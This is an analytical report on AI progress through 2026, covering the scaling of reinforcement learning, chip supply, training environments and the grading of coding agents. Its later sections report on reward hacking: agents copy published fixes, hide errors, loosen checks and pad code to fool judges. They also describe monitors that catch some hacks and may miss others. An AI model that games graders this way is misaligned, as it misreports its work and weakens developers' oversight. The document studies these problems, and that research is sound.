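The penalty is smaller in practice than in these calculations. They count the agent's hours, and agents often work much faster than people. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours, a job that would take an engineer weeks. A developer can also score a project at several points before it is finished. Agents may also learn habits on short tasks, such as checking their own work, that help them on longer ones. The more these habits carry over, the less practice on long tasks an agent needs, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they do.

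### Did progress slow in 2026?

If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from raising RL's share of compute from almost nothing, they should have started to fade once the share was large. The essay *METR Time Horizons* made this prediction in early 2026. It estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, twice the earlier pace, and that companies probably couldn't keep scaling up RL that quickly for much more than another year. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with a full return to the old seven-month doubling in 2027.

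Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

The predicted slowdown hadn't happened by the end of 2026. METR's November update gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost unchanged from before. A commenter on the essay had pointed out that 80% horizons seemed to be growing more slowly after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 fitted that pattern in February, but three months later Claude Mythos Preview more than tripled the 80% horizon.

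The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports on METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. From October 2025, its models' scores on AECI, the company's own index, grew at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

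The prediction missed a revival of pretraining. Ord had described pretraining as stalled, and Anthropic's loss did stay at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. But the loss had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, and it fell to 0.237 later that year with Claude Fable 5.2. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model reached 0.225 and scored 186.3 on AECI, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss also fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's capability scores didn't accelerate nearly as much, and researchers don't agree on why.

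Some of the year's progress may have come earlier than it would have at the usual rate of compute growth. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos Preview. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't repeat that increase every few months. METR's finding makes such an increase unlikely to explain the whole year's progress, though it may still explain Mythos.

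The prediction could still come true in 2027, but it will be hard to test. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks to work on safety, so slow progress early in the year could be due to that delay rather than to RL.

### The supply of chips

Chip supply is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are much better at that work. In November, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 and expected the growth to slow.

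AI companies still ran short of computing power. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the market in the second quarter. An engineer with several coding agents could use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year, and AI providers had begun to tighten usage limits. The price of renting H100 chips, which were four years old, had been falling but began to rise sharply.

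Early growth in computing power was easy because chipmakers could switch factories from other products to AI chips, but they are running out of products to displace. One analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The usual forecast is that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. After that, supply can grow only as fast as companies build new factories. Growth also depends on the specialised packaging that joins each processor to its memory, and on grid connections for data centres, which can take years to arrange.

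The leading AI companies can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI could therefore increase its compute several-fold by taking over chips that others use now. The five as a group have less room to grow. If they started with 45% of the world's AI compute, taking all the rest would give them only 2.2 times as much.

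AI companies may run short of money before they run short of chips. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság reports in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The largest cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for all of 2025. Lenders have started to distinguish between borrowers. Over three months, the extra interest they demand rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and by 1.78 points for Oracle. OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue this year but may spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in. Companies in that position depend on continued investment, and data centre construction would slow quickly if investors lost patience.

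### How much would slower growth in compute matter?

How much slower growth in compute would slow the growth in time horizons depends on how much of that growth comes from compute. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute and time horizons historically grew at about the same rate, 3- to 4-fold a year. If compute drives time horizons, a slowdown in compute would slow horizons equally. But horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. If compute still contributes a factor of 3.5, other improvements must contribute a factor of about 2.9.

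Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and we want to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Yearly growth in training compute | If horizons grow only with compute | If other improvements also multiply them by 2.9 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 2-fold | 3.4 years | 1.3 years |
| None | never | 2.2 years |

Slowing compute growth from 3.5-fold to 2-fold delays the month-long horizon by a year and a half in the middle column and by about four months in the right-hand column. The right-hand column fits recent data better, but it assumes that other improvements would continue at full speed without more chips. Researchers need chips to find those improvements, so a real slowdown would probably cause a longer delay than that column shows.

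A one-off loss of chips does less damage than a lasting fall in the growth rate. ChinaTalk points out in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that each step in capability requires multiplying compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. If training compute grows 3.5-fold a year, losing half of it sets a company back less than seven months.

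### Frontier models from modest training runs

Kaplan's December 2026 article contains the best evidence that training compute wasn't the main constraint. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips in 2025.

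Anthropic seems to have expected larger training runs. The AI writer Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Most of the models released the following year still used fewer than 10^26 operations, while Anthropic's best AECI score rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

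Kaplan's explanation is that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. A developer might even stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. *My picture of the present in AI*, written from outside the company, similarly guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, while training compute and data account for the rest.

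If training the best models takes only a month on part of a large data centre, a company could increase its training compute several times over during a chip shortage by using existing chips. The training run could leave less capacity for customers and research while it lasted, and a larger model would cost more to run.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also use it to run experiments and generate training data. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in this research compute accounts for a large part of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI. A company with few spare chips would find fewer algorithmic improvements.

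The size of the final training run seems to be a fairly weak constraint on building a superhuman coder in the next few years. A company with spare chips for RL would still need tasks that its model hadn't already mastered, because using more compute on mastered tasks only brings the model closer to the same performance ceiling.

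## Can enough varied training environments be built?

AI companies can already get plenty of environments for ordinary coding tasks. Public code supplies tens of thousands, and AI models can write simple environments for less than a dollar each. Environments for projects that take months or have no clear test of success are much harder to build, and agents need practice at both. How much this difficulty matters depends on how well skills from one environment carry over to work a model has never practised.

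### Inside a coding environment

Suppose a calendar program has a bug that makes it skip 29 February. A developer could turn the bug into a training environment with five parts:

- A container, which behaves like a separate computer, holds the program's code from before anyone fixed the bug, along with the other software it needs to run.
- A task description explains what is wrong, often in the words of the original bug report.
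- Tools let the agent read files, edit them and run commands.
- Hidden tests check the repaired program.
- A reset returns the container to its starting state, so that the next attempt doesn't begin with the bug already fixed.

To train on this task, a developer might start 16 identical containers and run a copy of the agent in each. One copy might find the code that handles dates, reproduce the bug, change a line and run the project's visible tests. The grader then runs the hidden tests, which include some that failed before the repair and some that already passed. All of them must now pass, which checks that the agent fixed the bug without breaking the code for other dates.

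Suppose four attempts pass and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average score (0.25) from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.43). Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These numbers set the direction and size of each adjustment to the model. The training program then deletes the containers and moves on to other tasks.

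A training step covers many tasks. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 separate copies of its environments per step, for 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the developer of the Chinese Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environment copies at once.

### Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

A model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score, so developers need tasks that it solves only some of the time. Zhang (2026) explains in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* that the learning signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate on the task. The signal is strongest at a 50% success rate and about a fifth as strong at 5%.

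Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for Epoch AI and heard that buyers often want tasks the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. A company might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

Environments therefore become less useful for training as the model improves. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with puzzle environments whose difficulty can be adjusted. In one, the model sorts lists of numbers, and the lists get longer once it sorts 90% of the current ones correctly. When the researchers fixed the difficulty at a low level, the model mastered every problem and stopped learning. When they fixed a wide range of difficulties, it kept learning, but slowly, because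 few problems were at the right difficulty for it.

Real software has no setting for difficulty. A developer can make a repair task harder by planting several bugs at once, but that doesn't turn it into a month-long project.

It also helps to choose tasks that match the agent's weaknesses. *EnvHarness* (2026) used up to 300 environments to build a collection of skills that the agent could look up, rather than to retrain the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark, the agent scored 52.1% with skills from environments aimed at its current limits and 50.4% with skills from the same number of untargeted environments.

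### Does practice carry over?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one environment at a time and then tested them in five. These are the gains, in percentage points, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
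| Answering questions with search results | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a simple grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Across this model and a smaller one, training raised scores by an average of 46 points in the practised environment and 3 points elsewhere. After training in the grid world, the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score fell from 29% to 10%. Skills carried over far better between tasks in the same environment. Practising only easy shopping tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones by 60 points. The models seem to have learned how a particular environment works more than how to approach an unfamiliar one.

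Training in more environments helps models with tasks they haven't trained on. Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 puzzle environments, then tested them on 50 others. All four did better on the unseen puzzles when they had trained on more kinds. Since a single puzzle environment can generate unlimited problems, the gain must have come from the variety of puzzles rather than the number of problems.

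The same researchers then took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had almost stopped improving on its original training problems and trained it in 400 new environments. Its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 points. More training on the original problems raised the score by only 0.5 points, even though it used over three times as much compute.

Even synthetic tasks can provide useful variety. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds and another on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The copy trained on synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither copy had been trained for.

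Adding more training environments eventually brings smaller gains. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, but the gains slowed after the first 500. Training in very few environments can be worse than training in none. Wang and colleagues found that training in 10 environments made a model much worse on other tests, while 100 helped and 526 helped more.

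These models are all much smaller than frontier models, which start RL with far more knowledge and may generalise better. Size made little difference in Xi and colleagues' experiments, though. In environments the models had not trained in, the average gain was 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for the larger one. Chetan Rane, head of product for agents at Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, said that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

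Long tasks may be a particular problem, because environments can cover hundreds of subjects and still do little to improve an agent's ability to carry them out. On one benchmark, training raised the score of Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model by 27 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, but by only 1 point on those that needed the most. The difference was smaller on a second benchmark, where the gains were 9 and 4.5 points.

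### How companies make environments

The most direct way to get more environments is to pay software engineers to build them and specialists, such as accountants or doctors, to write the tasks, solutions and grading rules. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an engineer at Mechanize, a start-up that makes coding environments, takes something that a leading model gets wrong and spends a week building an environment to fix it. At that pace, a thousand engineers would make about 50,000 environments a year.

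Converting public code takes much less labour. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started from 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 public repositories. A language model worked out how to install each program. The project kept a change only if at least one test failed without it and every such test passed with it. This and other checks left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original number. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

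A developer can get more tasks from each repository by planting new bugs in working code and keeping those that break a test. Private code is another source of tasks. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors spend huge amounts on companies' repositories, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their code.

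To train agents for office work, developers clone the applications that the agents need to learn. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A good copy of the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Another complained that many clones are too buggy to be useful. Developers can also combine clones to create tasks closer to an engineer's job. For example, an agent might be halfway through writing a feature when it receives a message in the copy of Slack asking for a different one.

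Agents can also practise by rebuilding existing software, as they do in the MirrorCode benchmark. This is probably the most promising source of long coding tasks, because there is a lot of software to copy and some of it took teams years to write. But an agent that copies a finished program gets no practice at deciding what to build.

Finally, AI models can write whole environments. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the names of 100 popular websites and had it invent 1,000 applications, such as online shops and travel services. For each one, GPT-5 wrote ten tasks, a database, tools for the agent and code to check the database afterwards. If the code didn't run, GPT-5 got the error message and tried again. The average environment had about 2,000 lines of code and cost 57 cents. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) used models to generate simple copies of apps for agents that work through a screen, and the agents'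 performance kept rising as the number of copies grew.

These environments have many faults. When AI reviewers checked a sample of Wang and colleagues' applications, they found bugs in 74% to 83% of them, and the bugs made 12% to 14% of the tasks impossible. Zeng and colleagues also tried using models to build their puzzles, but the models struggled to write unambiguous tasks and reliable graders, so the researchers built all 400 by hand.

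### What environments cost

Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, although a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Mechanize estimates that a company also spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, at least 20 times as many as DeepSeek took from GitHub. Training on 500,000 tasks would cost another $1.2 billion in compute.

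The market for training environments is growing quickly. More than 35 start-ups were selling them by January 2026, and one, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July (Dina (2026), *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that AI companies pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year for data of all kinds, and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030. The six largest Chinese AI developers account for about $500 million of spending with American data firms, although EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that nobody has a separate figure for environments.

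These sums are still small compared with the cost of chips. OpenAI is forecast to spend about $19 billion on research compute alone in 2026. The leading companies could therefore spend several times more on environments if they could find enough good ones.

Suppliers disagree about why good training environments are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers, thinks the experts are scarce. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and there are few to hire. "If you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop," he said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

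Both could be right about different skills. Millions of software engineers could write a coding task, but far fewer people have run a research project at a frontier AI company, and most of them are busy with further research.

### The dispute over missing data

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that AI can learn most valuable skills only through slow contact with the real world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disagrees, predicting that a lack of data will slow an intelligence explosion somewhat but won't stop it.

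Reed and Forethought disagree less than this suggests. Reed makes an exception for coding, and his essay is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every other field, such as medicine and politics. Forethought accepts that missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but is optimistic about what happens after that.

Reed assumes that models get good only at what they are trained to do. Xi and colleagues' results fit this well, but the models trained in hundreds of environments also improved in ones they had not been trained in. A company may therefore not need an environment for every part of a researcher's job, as long as its environments cover the main kinds of work.

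Reed then argues that the data for this practice mostly doesn't exist. The internet is full of advice on running a company, for example, but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Code is different because the text is the work itself. AI research falls in between. An AI company has its own code and experiment logs. Forethought points out that it can also watch its agents fail at real research and build environments around those failures.

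Records of long projects are scarcer. The LessWrong post *long form data bottlenecks might stall ai progress for years* argues that the AI 2027 scenario overlooked this shortage, even though the scenario's superhuman coder has to work reliably on projects that last months. A company with 1,000 researchers who each finish four projects a year would get 4,000 records a year, about a sixth of the number of coding tasks that DeepSeek used for one model. The records also wouldn't show what would have happened if the researchers had tried something else.

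A few thousand records might be enough for a model that learns more from the same amount of data (one with better *sample efficiency*). Human learning shows how much room models have to improve. Transformer notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed vastly more practice. Doctoral students learn to do research from a handful of projects.

Reed correctly replies that sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no data, but AI research has some. His other objection is more serious. Developers now get much more ability from each unit of compute than they used to, but he thinks this is largely because they have better data, not because their algorithms learn more from the same data. Forethought also finds this plausible and says it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved.

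Forethought expects AI to find a far more efficient learning algorithm during the intelligence explosion, but that algorithm can't help start the explosion. Before it starts, companies have to use today's methods or rely on people, with AI help, to find better ones.

Forethought thinks an algorithm developed inside a data centre would also work elsewhere, because learning algorithms transfer much better than the networks they train. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. The Transformer, a network design first used for text, also works for images and sound. But the new field offered plenty of data in each case, and AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as it needed. These examples are therefore weaker evidence that an algorithm can learn a new field from very little data. Human brains are a better example,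 since they can learn physics despite having evolved long before anyone studied it.

Reed doubts that AI researchers could recognise a good general learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing the algorithm on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software and the game World of Warcraft. This approach seems workable for AI research, which is also digital, but it is less convincing for work in a factory or a hospital.

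Reed is also sceptical of simulations, because a model that doesn't understand a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate, and nobody can know what customers will want until they choose. AI research is an easier case, because an AI can run real tests on the company's own computers. It can use a training method on a small model and measure the result. This doesn't require customers, though it takes chips and time, and small models can give misleading results.

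Forethought adds that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. In Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku environment, for example, a program removes numbers from a completed grid and checks the model's answer against the rules. There is no comparable method for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

Reed concludes that if simulation fails, AI companies will have to put their models to work throughout the economy to get the data. Forethought thinks the data could be collected quickly, since if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of every job. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt at using the recordings would fail, and that problems like this would add several years. This disagreement matters less for a software-only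 intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be good at AI research but doesn't require it to be good at making chips.

Forethought expects data to cause two slowdowns once AI matches human researchers. The first is that companies now improve their data largely by collecting the work of human experts. Beyond the human level, there is no better human work to collect, so AI has to produce the better data itself. The second is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Models work well with today's techniques partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. If AI invents a new technique, that material doesn't exist, and the next model may use the technique poorly until AI has written enough about it.

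Forethought thinks these problems slow every round of improvement by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. For example, if three rounds would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, a constant 50% delay would make them take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But progress would not accelerate if the problems got worse fast enough. If they didn't delay the first round but doubled the length of the second and quadrupled the length of the third, every round would take 12 months.

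There is little evidence about which is more likely. In *Agent-World*, an AI system looked for weaknesses in a 14-billion-parameter model and generated new tasks to fix them. The first round raised the model's score on a test of database work by 6.8 points, and the second raised it by only 1.8. However, the same AI wrote the tasks in both rounds, whereas in an intelligence explosion that AI would improve too.

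Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. That estimate excludes any delay before AI matches human researchers, for which Forethought gives no figure. Forethought thinks the answer depends on how well RL generalises as companies do more of it and, if it generalises badly, on how hard it is to gather data about AI research.

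## Can the work of AI agents be graded well enough?

AI companies can grade ordinary coding well enough for their agents to keep improving. Grading gets harder as tasks get longer and as more of their quality depends on things that tests don't check. Stronger agents are also better at exploiting whatever a grader misses, so developers have to keep improving their graders during training. In coding, they have mostly kept up. Research is harder to grade because the value of an idea may not be clear for months.

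### From proof checkers to human experts

The most reliable grader is a formal proof checker. The agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows logically from earlier ones. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 otherwise. False proofs almost never get through, but the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a conjecture into the formal language, the agent may get the full reward for proving something trivial.

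Unit tests run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They take few resources, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. A sorting program might handle all five test lists correctly and still crash on an empty one.

When no program can check the answer, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns the marks into a reward with a weighted average:

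r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here *c_j* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w_j* is the criterion's importance. Suppose a report on a failed experiment has to identify the cause (weight 5), rule out the main alternative (3) and be brief (1). A report that fails only to rule out the alternative gets 6/9, or 0.67. A unit test is the special case with one criterion. Rubrics fail when an answer meets the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, or when confident writing leads the grading model to score an answer too highly.

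A trained judge needs no list. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, usually with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If an answer's score *s* is 2 points higher than another's, there is an 88% chance that people would prefer it. The judge can learn to recognize qualities that nobody wrote down, but it also learns people's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Its scores become unreliable if training leads the agent to write answers unlike any that people compared.

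Human experts catch the most errors, but they can't review enough work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models of that name, describes training steps with about 25,000 attempts each. At ten minutes per attempt, reviewing a single step would take one expert over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, argues that a grader should be cheap, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, but that each common grader for coding agents lacks one of these qualities. Unit tests check only a small part of what people want, agents learn to exploit model judges, and experts are too slow.

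### What grading errors do to training

Suppose an agent gets a hard task right in 5% of its attempts, and the grader passes 95% of right attempts and 10% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, on average, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The grader passes 47.5 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones, so only a third of the rewarded attempts are right.

The same grader does much better when the agent succeeds more often:

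| Attempts that are right | Rewarded attempts that are right, if 10% of wrong ones pass | The same, if 1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.7% |

Hard tasks therefore need the most accurate graders. Grading errors also make it difficult to tell which tasks are hard. With the 10% grader, an agent would appear to solve an impossible task 10% of the time, and a company looking for tasks its model can only just do might choose the impossible task for training.

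The harm these errors do depends on their cause. If the grader passes wrong attempts at random, training still favours right attempts, since they have a 95% chance of a reward and wrong ones have only 10%. The agent therefore learns the right thing, but more slowly.

Suppose the 95 wrong attempts all pass because they use the same shortcut. Training then reinforces the shortcut about twice as often as real solutions. Both become more common as failed attempts become rarer, and the agent may end up passing nearly every time while being right only about a third of the time.

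The table also assumes that wrong attempts are equally easy to catch however strong the agent is. A stronger agent may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If it gets half its attempts right and the grader now passes half of the wrong ones, only 66% of its rewarded attempts are right, down from 90%.

### Code that passes its tests

METR has compared test results with human review twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time.

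METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and found that no project could use any of them as they stood. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that each passing attempt would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the original working time. This was a small study of an early 2025 model, and both projects have unusually high standards.

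The larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used reviewers with more authority. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict when they review code, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%.

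Even with this adjustment, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes only because they were badly written, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. If a company had used these tests as its grader, about half the rewards would have gone to work that maintainers didn't want.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

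Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description didn't mention, so an agent could fix the bug and still fail because it had chosen another name.

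Such faults are probably much rarer among easier problems. When METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, they found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one.

The faulty tests also make very high scores suspicious. OpenAI's 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model scored 95% in June 2026. If that score covers all 500 problems, Fable 5 failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered nearly or completely impossible. It may have guessed what the tests required, or seen the original fixes during pretraining. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

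### When agents exploit the grader

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". In bug-fixing tasks, a common hack is to find the fix that the project's developers published and copy it. The copied code is correct and passes the tests, but the agent has practised searching instead of debugging.

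The Qwen Team had already removed later versions of the code from its environments and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Agents still found published solutions in about 4% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training would tend to make this hack more common.

The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. Between rounds of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of attempts for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

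| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A company that looked only at the bottom row would have chosen the worse model. But the monitor's success is less certain than the table suggests, because the same monitor was used both to train the agent and to count its hacks. The agent may have learned some hacks that the monitor misses.

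Xiaomi's developers put more work into the environments before training. They deleted leftover files that could reveal a solution, blocked network access and had an AI agent look for remaining weaknesses. After each round of repairs, the agent tried again, until it could no longer find a working hack in any environment. During training, a grader set the reward to zero for every confirmed hack. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that these stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, which could still mean almost 500 in each step of 25,000 attempts.

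Newer models also seem less inclined to cheat. Anthropic gives its models coding problems whose tests can only be passed with a hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of these problems and Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45%. Telling the models not to hack reduced the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Rates on ordinary tasks should be much lower, since an agent that can solve the problem has less reason to cheat.

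### Grading work without a single right answer

Many coding tasks have several correct solutions, some much better than others. For some of its tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* combines tests with a rubric by multiplying three numbers:

R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

*R_test* is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The other two are a grader's scores for the quality of the code and for how carefully the agent worked. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A failing attempt gets 0 whatever the grader's scores, so the agent can't make up for failed tests by persuading the grader. But this method doesn't help when a faulty test rejects good code.

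For the rest of the coding tasks, a trained judge compares all the attempts at a task and, among those that passed, gives more credit to the better ones. Without this judge, the model's attempts grew much longer and its pass rate became hard to improve. It also picked up bad habits that raised its chance of passing, such as hiding errors and loosening checks. With the judge, it wrote smaller and more precise changes.

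Web pages are harder to grade because they have to look good and respond properly to the user. The Qwen Team judged eight models on 671 web tasks, using rubrics that averaged 26 criteria. The resulting rankings were close to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91. But in comparisons between two pages, the rubric-based judgments agreed with people's only 34% to 41% of the time.

Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but the low figure still matters for training. The judge can be accurate enough to rank models, because averaging over hundreds of tasks removes many of its errors. But reinforcement learning compares attempts at a single task, so those errors aren't averaged out.

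Models also learned to write longer and longer code to exploit judges that were given only code and screenshots. The Qwen Team replaced these judges with one that opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and scores what happens. Code length then stayed stable. Training a model on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge, raised its score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

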